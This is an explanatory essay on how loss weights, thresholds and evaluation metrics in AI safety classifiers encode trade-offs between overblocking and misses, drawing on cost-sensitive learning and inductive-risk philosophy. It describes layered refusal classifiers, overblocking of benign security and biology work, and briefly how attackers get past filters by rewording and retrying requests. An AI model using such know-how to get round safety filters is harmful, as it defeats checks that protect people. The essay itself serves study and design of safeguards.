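# Loss weights and thresholds in AI safety classifiers as value judgments

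## Safety classifiers and their two kinds of error

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores content, or a request to an AI system, for harm, so that a larger system can block, reroute or report it. Social networks run these classifiers on posts, and AI companies run them on people's conversations with their models. The classifiers make two kinds of error. Overblocking (a false positive, or wrongful block) means acting against something harmless, and underblocking (a false negative, or miss) means letting something harmful through. With any given classifier, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common, so whoever runs the system has to decide how many wrongful blocks are acceptable to prevent one miss. Developers often decide this by setting a number in a training script or a cut-off on a score, without writing down the trade-off it implies.

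### Three uses

The most familiar use of safety classifiers is moderating posts. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, an AI model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to human reviewers. Most of the millions of daily removals happen automatically, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Meta (2022) illustrates the difficulty with three images: a misleading post about public health, a screenshot of that post with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a nearly identical image in which two small changes of wording make the headline true. If the system matches images too loosely, it removes the accurate post, along with millions of others that break no rule. If it matches too strictly, it treats the screenshot as new and leaves the false headline up.

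AI companies use classifiers to refuse requests. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, comes with separate, smaller AI systems that look for requests about hacking and dangerous biology, among other things. People with very different intentions can use the same words. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A vaccine researcher's request for help growing the pathogen may look much like a request from someone who wants to release it.

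Companies also look for misuse by account holders, which means assessing a person on evidence that builds up over time. Suppose a user of OpenAI's ChatGPT asks about past shootings, then about weapons, then about the layout of a particular school. Any one of these questions could come from a novelist or a worried parent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that a pattern across conversations can be alarming even when each message seems harmless. It also says that the company uses classifiers and other automated tools to flag such accounts for its staff to read. Even if the staff dismiss the flag, an innocent user has lost some privacy because a stranger has read part of their conversations.

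### From score to action

When a developer asks Fable 5 to check a program for security holes, automated checks cover the request and everything else the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

A classifier outputs a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score is above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page, gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the cases it scores at 0.1 turn out to be harmful. Even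 then, 0.5 is a poor default threshold when harmful cases are rare or when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

Real systems may apply several thresholds in a row. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations and needs very little computation, scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a first threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange. The system then takes a weighted average of the two scores and refuses only if the average exceeds a second threshold. A false alarm at the second stage stops someone's work, but one at the first stage only uses a little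 computing time and nobody notices it, so the engineers can set the first threshold low.

If a developer's request scores too high in the Claude app, the system by default sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user about the switch. A company that uses Fable 5 through Anthropic's API gets a refusal instead, unless it has set up its own fallback. The refusal usually names a category, such as "cyber", and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* acknowledges that benign security work can trigger it.

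Human review and reporting are mostly part of misuse detection. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. If they see an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

### A million requests

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful, is then 0.01%. The engineers can run their classifier at either of two settings. Three measures describe what each setting does:

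- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are in fact harmful.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 80 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 20 |
| Wrongful blocks | about 5,000 | about 500 |
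| Precision | about 1.9% | about 14% |

About 98 of every 100 requests that Setting A blocks are harmless, even though the first two rows show that it catches nearly every harmful request and wrongly flags only one harmless request in 200. This happens because there are 9,999 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even one in 200 of them far exceeds the number of harmful requests. Psychologists call ignoring this imbalance the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict unethical behavior, accounts for the imbalance by reporting precision at a more realistic base rate of 8%, an estimate of the share of malicious queries in real use. At that rate, Setting A would have a precision of about 94%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's recall and false-positive rate about how many of the blocks will be mistakes without also knowing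 how common the harm is, which depends a good deal on how broadly someone has defined it.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is misleading here because a classifier that never flags anything would score highest. It would be right 99.99% of the time, compared with 99.5% for Setting A and 99.95% for Setting B. Google advises against using accuracy on such lopsided data for this reason.

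Moving from setting B to setting A catches 15 more harmful requests and adds about 4,500 wrongful blocks, or about 300 for each extra catch. Which setting is better depends on how many wrongful blocks one considers as bad as one miss. Anyone whose number is above 300 should prefer A, and anyone whose number is below 300 should prefer B. Engineers who choose A act as though a miss were at least 300 times as bad as a wrongful block, whether or not they thought of that number.

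Setting A makes about 53 wrongful blocks per harmful request caught, but this average hides a large difference between the first 80 catches and the last 15. Setting B makes the first 80 catches with about six wrongful blocks each, while moving to Setting A to catch the other 15 adds about 300 each. A decision should therefore compare neighboring operating points (an operating point is the pair of error rates that results from a given classifier and threshold).

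Tests of actual classifiers show the same trade-off. The fast request filter in *CT0* (2026), a paper on an AI model for cybersecurity, caught 88.9% of harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.3. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised those rates to 95.5% and 16.2%. The test used only 210 harmless requests, all from a set of adversarial prompts, so its false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary traffic.

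### What a better classifier changes

A better classifier separates harmful from harmless cases more accurately, so it can reduce both kinds of error at once and improve safety without refusing more harmless users. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that, in early tests, a new system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that their newest system refused less traffic than the previous generation, and that attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it per attempt. Some disputes about thresholds arise because the classifier is mediocre, and the best response to those is to build a better one.

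Whatever a classifier's quality, its developers must still choose which kind of error to allow more of, because some harmless cases score higher than some harmful ones and no threshold can separate them. Companies have made this choice in opposite directions. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely benign, which the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

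A team that improves its classifier must also choose which errors to reduce. It can reduce either misses or wrongful blocks while holding the other steady, or reduce both by a smaller amount. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it aimed mainly to reduce wrongful blocks. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, and the company checked that the new version would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

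### Where the choice enters

Training sets much of the balance between the two errors before anyone chooses a threshold, although the threshold is the most visible place to set it. A classifier learns from labeled examples. For each example, the training procedure computes a loss, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. It then adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Under the usual formula, a harmful example adds about 0.1 to the loss if the classifier scores it at 0.9, and about 2.3 if the classifier scores it at 0.1.

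A class weight is a number that multiplies the penalty for errors on one class, usually the rare harmful one. With a weight of 10, the badly scored harmful example adds 23 to the loss instead of 2.3, and training pushes up the scores of anything resembling it. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, explicitly offers the weight as a way to trade recall against precision. A weight above 1 raises recall and a weight below 1 raises precision, according to R Documentation's *nn_bce_with_logits_loss*, which covers the same function in R. For an example with 100 positive cases and 300 negative ones, it recommends a weight of 3.

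That recommendation depends only on the number of examples in each class. So does the "balanced" option in the scikit-learn library's *compute_class_weight* function, which weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. Applied to the million requests above, it would make each harmful example count 9,999 times as much as each harmless one, whether the harm was mild rudeness or a nerve agent.

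The balance between wrongful blocks and misses can enter at six places:

- Labels. Someone writes the rules for what counts as harmful, and people or models apply them to the training examples. Anthropic's retraining in August began here, with a rewrite of the classifier's written rules that carved out benign uses in detail. Labels also decide what counts as an error in the first place: if the rules class a vaccine question as harmful, blocking it never shows up as a wrongful block.
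- The data mix, meaning how many harmful examples the training set contains, and how many harmless ones that look harmful. DS100's *From Probabilities to Classification*, a data science textbook chapter, lists resampling the data and penalizing errors on the rare class more heavily as two remedies for the same imbalance.
- The loss weight, which can do much the same work as a change of threshold.
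- The threshold itself, or several of them. Engineers can move it without retraining anything.
- The reward. AI models also decline requests on their own, with no separate classifier involved, because developers train them to. Where that training uses numerical rewards, the penalty for a needless refusal, set against the penalty for a harmful answer, plays the part of the cost ratio.
- The action that follows a flag. A wrongful block that produces a slightly weaker answer from another model is a nuisance, and 300 of them may be a fair price for one serious miss. Other actions cost far more. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, software companies that build on OpenAI's models can tag each of their users with an identifier, and a high-confidence violation cuts that identifier off from the models completely. OpenAI cannot currently unblock it.

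## What a class weight does to a classifier's decisions

If engineers give harmful examples a class weight of 20 and block every request that scores above 0.5, they in effect block every request with more than about a 4.8% chance of being harmful. Anyone who knows the weight and the threshold can calculate that cutoff, as well as how many wrongful blocks the team counted as equal to one miss.

### From weight to threshold

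Most classifiers train on a loss called cross-entropy. If a classifier gives an example the score p, and the harmful class has weight w, the loss is

−w × log(p) if the example is harmful,

−log(1 − p) if it is harmless.

Now take a large group of requests that look identical to the classifier, and let q be the share of them that is harmful. The classifier has to give them all the same score, so their average loss is

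−w × q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p).

Training searches for the p that makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives w × q / p = (1 − q) / (1 − p), which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q).

The left side is the odds of harm implied by the classifier's score, and the right side is the true odds multiplied by w. With no weighting (w = 1), p equals q and the classifier is calibrated. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, so the system flags a request when the true odds of harm exceed 1/w, or equivalently when the true probability exceeds 1/(1 + w). For w = 20, that cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

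If 50 of 1,000 identical-looking requests are harmful, a weight of 20 on harmful requests makes those 50 count as 1,000, against 950 harmless ones. The ideal score is 1,000/1,950, or about 0.51, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 blocks all 1,000 requests. If only 40 are harmful, they count as 800 against 960, the ideal score is about 0.45, and the system allows all 1,000.

A score of 0.51 for requests with a 5% chance of harm is no longer the probability of harm. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) describes this conflict between weighting and calibration and offers a correction that amounts to dividing the odds by the weight. The correction restored calibration in a pneumonia classifier.

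### From cost to threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, reached the same threshold by starting from the consequences of each decision. Let a wrongful block cost 1 unit, let a miss cost R units, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking a request that has probability q of being harmful then has an expected cost of 1 − q. Letting it through has an expected cost of q × R. Blocking is cheaper when q × R is larger than 1 − q, and so when

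q > 1 / (1 + R).

This is the previous formula with R in place of w. A class weight used with a threshold of 0.5 is therefore the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a wrongful block. A team that sets the weight to 20 acts as though 20 wrongful blocks were as bad as one miss.

The rule doesn't require an absolute figure for the loss from a miss, because only the ratio of the losses affects the decision. If correct decisions also bring losses or gains, the loss from an error is the difference between getting that case wrong and getting it right. Elkan concludes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. The "safety margin" in Fable 5's classifiers follows the same logic.

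### Weighting, resampling and moving the threshold

Engineers who want a ratio of 20 to 1 can get it in several ways. They can train with a weight of 20 and cut at 0.5. They can train without weights and cut at 0.048. Or they can change the training data, by keeping a random one in 20 of the harmless examples or copying every harmful example 20 times, and again cut at 0.5. Elkan proved the general rule for resampling: to make a cut at p₀ behave like a cut at p\*, multiply the number of harmless examples by

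[p\* / (1 − p\*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

With p\* = 1/21 and p₀ = 0.5, this comes to 1/20.

These methods are equivalent only if the deletion is random and the classifier learns the probabilities accurately. If engineers delete the easy harmless examples and keep the ones that resemble attacks, they change the kind of harmless examples in the data as well as their share, and the formula no longer applies. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) points out that the odds rule describes the ideal solution to the weighted training problem, and reviews several kinds of learning method that depart from it. Whether large neural networks follow the rule is an empirical question.

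There is some reason to move the threshold instead of weighting the loss. Elkan argued that rebalancing the data had little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time, and recommended training on the data as given and applying the costs afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) identifies a different problem with heavy weights. At 99 to 1, the ideal score is already about 0.92 for a case with a 10% chance of harm, and 0.99 for a case with a 50% chance. The ideal score changes little over most of the range, so training does little to make the classifier distinguish such cases. Applying the same 99 to 1 ratio after training avoids this problem.

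The adjustments also multiply. For a weight w and a threshold t, the cost ratio is

w × (1 − t) / t,

and any resampling multiplies it again. Imagine that one engineer trains with a weight of 20, and a colleague who also wants 20 to 1 lowers the threshold to 0.048. Together they have chosen 400 to 1, and the system now flags anything with more than a 0.25% chance of harm. An outsider who knows the threshold but not the weight would badly underestimate how strict the system is.

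### The cost ratios inside common defaults

Engineers can avoid picking a number by using a standard weighting option, or by choosing whichever threshold maximizes a standard metric. They still end up with a cost ratio. For a calibrated classifier, the usual defaults work out as follows:

| Default | Flags cases with a true probability above | Cost ratio at a 1% base rate | Cost ratio at a 0.01% base rate |
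|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on ordinary traffic | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Inverse-frequency weights, cut at 0.5 | the base rate | 99 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 |
| Best Youden's index | the base rate | 99 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 |
| Best accuracy on a half-and-half test set | the base rate | 99 to 1 | 9,999 to 1 |
| Best F1 score, where that score is 0.8 | 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Best F1 score, where that score is 0.2 | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

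Accuracy counts every error equally, so it implies 1 to 1. It is still very popular. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and found that accuracy was the most common metric for binary classifiers at two of them. (The third, on health, favored the area under the curve, discussed below.)

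Inverse-frequency weights, such as scikit-learn's "balanced" option, give harmful examples 99 times the weight of harmless ones when 1% of examples are harmful. The threshold for flagging is then 1/(1 + 99), which equals the base rate, so the system flags everything riskier than average. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, called both equal costs and inverse-frequency costs "almost certainly inappropriate", because people adopt them for convenience without considering how severe the errors are.

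Youden's index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for diagnostic tests, is recall minus the false-positive rate. In the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful, catching one more harmful request raises recall by 1/100, and wrongly blocking one more harmless request raises the false-positive rate by 1/999,900, so one catch offsets 9,999 wrongful blocks. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) showed that the index treats the two errors as equally undesirable only when half the population is ill, though Youden wrote that it assumes they are. If 25% are ill, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms, and if 75% are ill, one false alarm counts as much as three missed patients. Smits doubts that an oncologist would worry less about missing lung cancer in men because more men have it.

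The same oddity would arise in AI safety. If half the malicious users of a service gave up, Youden's index would count one miss as equal to about twice as many wrongful blocks as before, although a miss would do no more damage. Smits defends the index for screening tests where a positive result only means seeing a doctor. By that reasoning, it could suit a first-stage classifier that uses little compute, such as the probe that Cunningham and colleagues put in front of a larger classifier. But people also recommend the index more generally. For example, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, advises setting the judge's threshold by maximizing Youden's index.

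A half-and-half test set has the same effect, because it makes harmful cases look far more common than they are. Elkan gives a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. When half the examples are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means a request has a 90% chance of being harmful. In traffic where 0.01% of requests are harmful, the same request has about a 0.09% chance, assuming that harmful requests look the same in both settings and so do harmless ones.

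F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × catches / (cases flagged + cases actually harmful).

Suppose the system flags one more case, which has probability s of being harmful. On average, this adds 2s to the numerator of F1 and exactly 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half the F1 it achieves, as *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved for calibrated classifiers. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5.

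Maximizing F1 ties the relative weight of misses and false alarms to the quality of the classifier, which makes little sense. With a mediocre classifier whose best F1 is 0.2, it treats a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and improving the classifier to 0.8 lowers that to 1.5 times. If the classifier is useless and gives every case the same score, the best F1 comes from flagging everything. The decision on one case also depends on the others in the batch. As Lipton and colleagues explain, a case with a 10% chance of being positive gets flagged if it is the riskiest in its batch, but not if it is among many cases at 50%, where the threshold rises to about a third.

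At a base rate of 0.01%, two engineers could tune the same classifier on two reasonable metrics and end up with cost ratios of 1.5 to 1 and 9,999 to 1.

### The area under the curve

Engineers often compare classifiers before anyone has picked a threshold, usually by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Because AUC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, it also seems not to depend on a judgment about how bad each kind of error is.

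Hand argued that AUC does imply a judgment about costs, and that the judgment is different for each classifier. AUC averages performance over thresholds, giving each threshold a weight that depends on how many cases score near it. Since every cost ratio has its own best threshold, this amounts to averaging over cost ratios. If a calibrated classifier scores most cases near 0.05, its AUC mostly reflects performance when a miss is about 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If another scores most cases near 0.5, its AUC mostly reflects performance when the two errors are about equally bad. But how bad a miss is doesn't depend on which classifier is being tested. Hand compared this to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

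Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem arises only if users always choose the best threshold for their costs. Many users do not know how to do this, and the best threshold on test data may not remain the best. If the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and the costs vary independently of it, AUC tracks expected loss in the same way for every classifier.

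In *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (2021), Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept the mathematics but reject the assumption that every position in the ranking is equally likely to be chosen as the threshold. For example, someone screening for a disease that affects one person in 2 million will not want to flag 90% of the population.

I think this last objection is decisive for safety classifiers.

 

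In *One Curve, Different Weights*, Baranovski (2026) shows that AUC equals one half plus the average Youden index, where the average is taken evenly over the share of cases flagged, from 0 to 100%. A service that will flag less than 1% of its traffic will therefore never use the thresholds that cover 99% of that range.

In an example from Baranovski, a lender with money for three loans ranks ten applicants with two models, whose AUCs are 0.80 and 0.72. One of the top three applicants under the 0.80 model defaults, while all three under the 0.72 model repay. The first model has the higher AUC because it ranks applicants better near the bottom of the list, where the order doesn't affect who gets a loan.

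Hand's alternative, the H-measure, requires researchers to state a spread of plausible cost ratios in advance and apply it to every classifier. For researchers with no view about costs, Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend a default spread that peaks at the inverse-frequency ratio, even though Hand had earlier criticized fixing costs at that ratio. They reason that if missing a rare case also did little harm, missing all of them would do very little harm. This is a fair reason to set the ratio above 1 to 1, but not a reason to choose 99 to 1 or 9,999 to 1 in particular.

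### A threshold with no known misses

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, compared a Youden threshold with a much stricter one. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples of a toxicity dataset. The stricter threshold, which they call "pessimistic", is the lowest score that any harmful test example received, so the classifier misses none of them. Their reported precision and recall correspond to these counts:

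| Classifier | Youden threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Zero-miss threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 0.13 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 0.80 | 100 | 3 |

Kezins and colleagues call the Youden threshold optimal. On this test set, where half the examples are harmful, it is optimal for someone who considers the two errors equally bad. In traffic where 1% of examples are harmful, the same threshold would be optimal only for someone who considers missing a harmful example 99 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

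For BERT, switching to the zero-miss threshold catches 14 more harmful examples and flags 53 more harmless ones, or about four for each extra catch. With a 1% base rate, it would flag about 375 for each extra catch. The rule ignores this ratio. If one harmful example had scored even lower, the rule would have lowered the threshold to catch it, however many more harmless examples that flagged. The implied cost ratio is therefore infinite, because no number of wrongful blocks could justify missing one known harmful example. This is an extreme case of limiting one type of error instead of weighing both, and it lets a single odd or mislabeled example decide the threshold for everyone.

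Even an infinite cost ratio does not prevent misses on new examples. In theory, a new harmful example from the same source as the first 100 has about a 1% chance of scoring below all of them. When Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on 10,000 known harmful examples, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all well below the zero-miss thresholds. To catch all 10,000, Llama's threshold would have to drop from 0.80 to 0.003.

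The paper's main purpose is to give mathematical guarantees about such classifiers, which also depend on the threshold. One method fits a statistical model to the classifier's internal activations on harmful text, then calculates how much of the modeled harm would score above the threshold. For the same BERT classifier, the result was 55% at the Youden threshold and 100% at the zero-miss threshold. But the zero-miss threshold also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless examples, so a reader needs to see the false-positive rate next to any such guarantee.

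### Where the formula breaks down

A single weight treats every miss as equally bad and every wrongful block as equally bad. In Elkan's credit card example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 23%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2.3%. A hate speech classifier with one weight makes no such adjustment, although its misses range from a crude insult to incitement to violence. In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) notes that the harm an error does to people can depend on the particular case, while the usual loss functions only compare a prediction with a label. Separate weights for separate kinds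 of harm reduce the problem, but cases still vary within each kind.

The formula also assumes that requests which look a certain way keep the same probability of being harmful, but attackers can change this by rewording blocked requests and trying again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, a person who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Recall measured on a fixed set of prompts will therefore overstate how many attackers the filter stops. A lower threshold may catch fewer attackers than it did in testing, while wrongly blocking more ordinary users, who have no reason to disguise their requests.

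Finally, the formula applies to true probabilities, and a classifier's scores may be wrong. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple type, tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and he advised finding the right threshold by experiment. Flores and colleagues cite a proof that choosing the best threshold this way amounts to recalibrating the classifier. The experiment requires labeled cases near the threshold. This is manageable at 20 to 1, where about 48 of every 1,000 such cases should be harmful. At 9,999 to 1, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 borderline cases to find one harmful one, so it would be very hard to check that the threshold is even roughly right.

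## Whether choosing a weight is a value judgment

People who call a class weight a value judgment may mean that nobody can justify the number without deciding how bad each kind of error is, that the engineers never thought about that, or that the decision wasn't the engineers' to make. The second and third claims are independent, because a company could think hard about a weight and still be the wrong body to choose it, and a public regulator could choose one carelessly. Philosophers have mostly argued for the first claim, under the name of inductive risk, which is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on uncertain evidence.

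### How much evidence is enough

The classic statement comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
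4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in the ethical sense.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The threshold formula from cost-sensitive learning gives the confidence required in each case. If wrongly passing the drug is 999 times as bad as wrongly discarding it, the manufacturer should pass it only when at least 99.9% sure that it is safe. If shipping bad buckles is 4 times as bad as scrapping good ones, 80% is enough.

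For a safety classifier, the hypothesis is that a request is harmful, and the system acts on it by blocking the request. Under step 4, the threshold should depend on how bad it is to block a harmless request relative to allowing a harmful one.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists face the same choice long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Regulators came to rely heavily on a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin for two years. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumors. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted, and four votes counted as "consensus". A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers. Dioxin then looks safer than it is, and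 the rules on it may become too lax. (Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 reading.) Calling every borderline growth cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry pays for unnecessary regulation.

Labeling posts for a safety classifier is much the same job. When labelers disagree about a borderline post, the majority decides. The training data then records only "harmful" or "harmless", so an engineer who uses it later can't tell which way the labelers leaned when in doubt.

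Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but that wanting a hypothesis to be true is never evidence for it. She also allows scientists to ignore the consequences of an error when it is extremely unlikely or would affect nothing outside their research, but neither exception applies to safety classifiers.

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca 2021) applies the argument to binary classifiers. Its main example is a bank that uses a classifier to approve loans. A bank that cares more about taking profitable risks will treat rejecting a good customer as the worse error, while one that cares more about security will treat accepting a bad customer as worse. Training on the same data with these two weightings produces two different models, and nothing in the data determines which is right.

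Karaca reaches this conclusion through underdetermination, the problem that many models fit any finite set of data. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some arguments of this type too hasty, but agrees that building a real system involves value judgments. A simpler argument applies to weights. An engineer could know the exact probability that each request is harmful and still not know how many wrongful blocks to accept to prevent one miss. That ratio isn't an estimate of anything in the training data, so more data won't supply it.

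According to Karaca, some parts of the work remain free of social values, such as checking whether a model's predictions match the labels in a test set. This seems right, although someone had to choose the test set. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, want AI benchmark designers to document the values behind such choices. Karaca also considers whether a metric such as F1 is appropriate for imbalanced classes to be a purely factual question. This is harder to accept, because a team that maximizes F1 commits itself to a ratio between how bad false positives are and how bad false negatives are.

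### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected step 1. Suppose a scientist has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The doctor should demand more certainty than the vet, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch on behalf of both will serve one of them badly. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for those with less at stake. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet decide.

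Developers of safety classifiers should provide calibrated scores so that each organization using the classifier can choose its own threshold. A homework app for children and a company that tests software for security holes, for example, should probably not use the same threshold for questions about hacking.

But Jeffrey never denied that the doctor's decision involves values. He objected to having the scientist make it. If a developer publishes only scores, whoever sets the threshold makes the value judgment, and at many AI companies that will be a colleague. Jeffrey also accepted that in industrial quality control everyone knows what will happen to a batch that fails. Similarly, the developers of a classifier that automatically blocks requests know what the score is for, so they can't claim not to know the consequences.

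A developer that publishes only scores still makes some value judgments, because customers can undo a class weight if they know it but can't undo the labels. Suppose that of 1,000 similar requests, 20 are clearly harmful, 920 are clearly harmless and 60 divide the labelers. If the labeling rules count doubtful cases as harmful, a calibrated classifier will score these requests at 0.08. If the rules count them as harmless, it will score the requests at 0.02. Each classifier would pass a calibration test against its own labels, but a customer who considers one miss as bad as 20 wrongful blocks has a threshold of about 0.048, and so would block all 1,000 requests with the first classifier and none with the second.

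Rudner had a different answer to people who would report only probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but conceded that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. The labeling problem seems a stronger reason to doubt that scores are neutral, because it doesn't depend on what "accepting" means.

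*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) offers a more flexible version of Jeffrey's position. Scientists who lack good probabilities can give a range, say what they can't rule out, or make their results conditional on an assumption. They can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic. Betz quotes an objection from a 2009 book by Douglas that deciding an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough is also a moral judgment. He answers that a weak enough claim leaves no doubt that should worry a decision maker.

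His main example is the UN climate panel's guidance to its report authors on uncertainty. A reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, objects that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise argues that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgments in practice.

Whoever is right about climate reports, Betz's method would work well in a classifier's documentation. A developer could write that anyone who considers a miss as bad as 20 wrongful blocks should use a certain threshold, and then list the errors to expect, without endorsing the figure of 20. But a running filter can't be hedged in this way. It has to block the request, allow it, or do something in between, such as sending it to a weaker model, and each of these needs a cut-off. So even if Betz has refuted step 1 for scientific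 advice, a very similar claim remains true of automated decisions.

### Correcting for imbalance

An engineer might object that a class weight has nothing to do with ethics. Harmful examples are rare, so they may have little effect on a classifier trained on the raw data, and the weight corrects for that.

Choosing a weight is not always a value judgment. If one example in 10,000 is harmful and training uses batches of 256, only about one batch in 40 will contain a harmful example. Weighting harmful examples by sampling them more often may help the model learn what they look like. If the engineer then converts the scores back to real probabilities and chooses a threshold separately, the weight was a training aid and implies no view about how bad each kind of error is.

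If the engineer leaves the weight in and blocks everything scored above 0.5, the weight determines how much worse the system treats a miss than a wrongful block, whatever the reason for adding it. Calling the weight a correction for rarity is misleading, because an ideally trained classifier is calibrated without any weight, however rare the harm. It catches few harmful cases at a threshold of 0.5 because few cases are more likely than not to be harmful. That is a problem only for someone who thinks the system should block cases with a lower probability of harm, and so thinks misses are worse than wrongful blocks.

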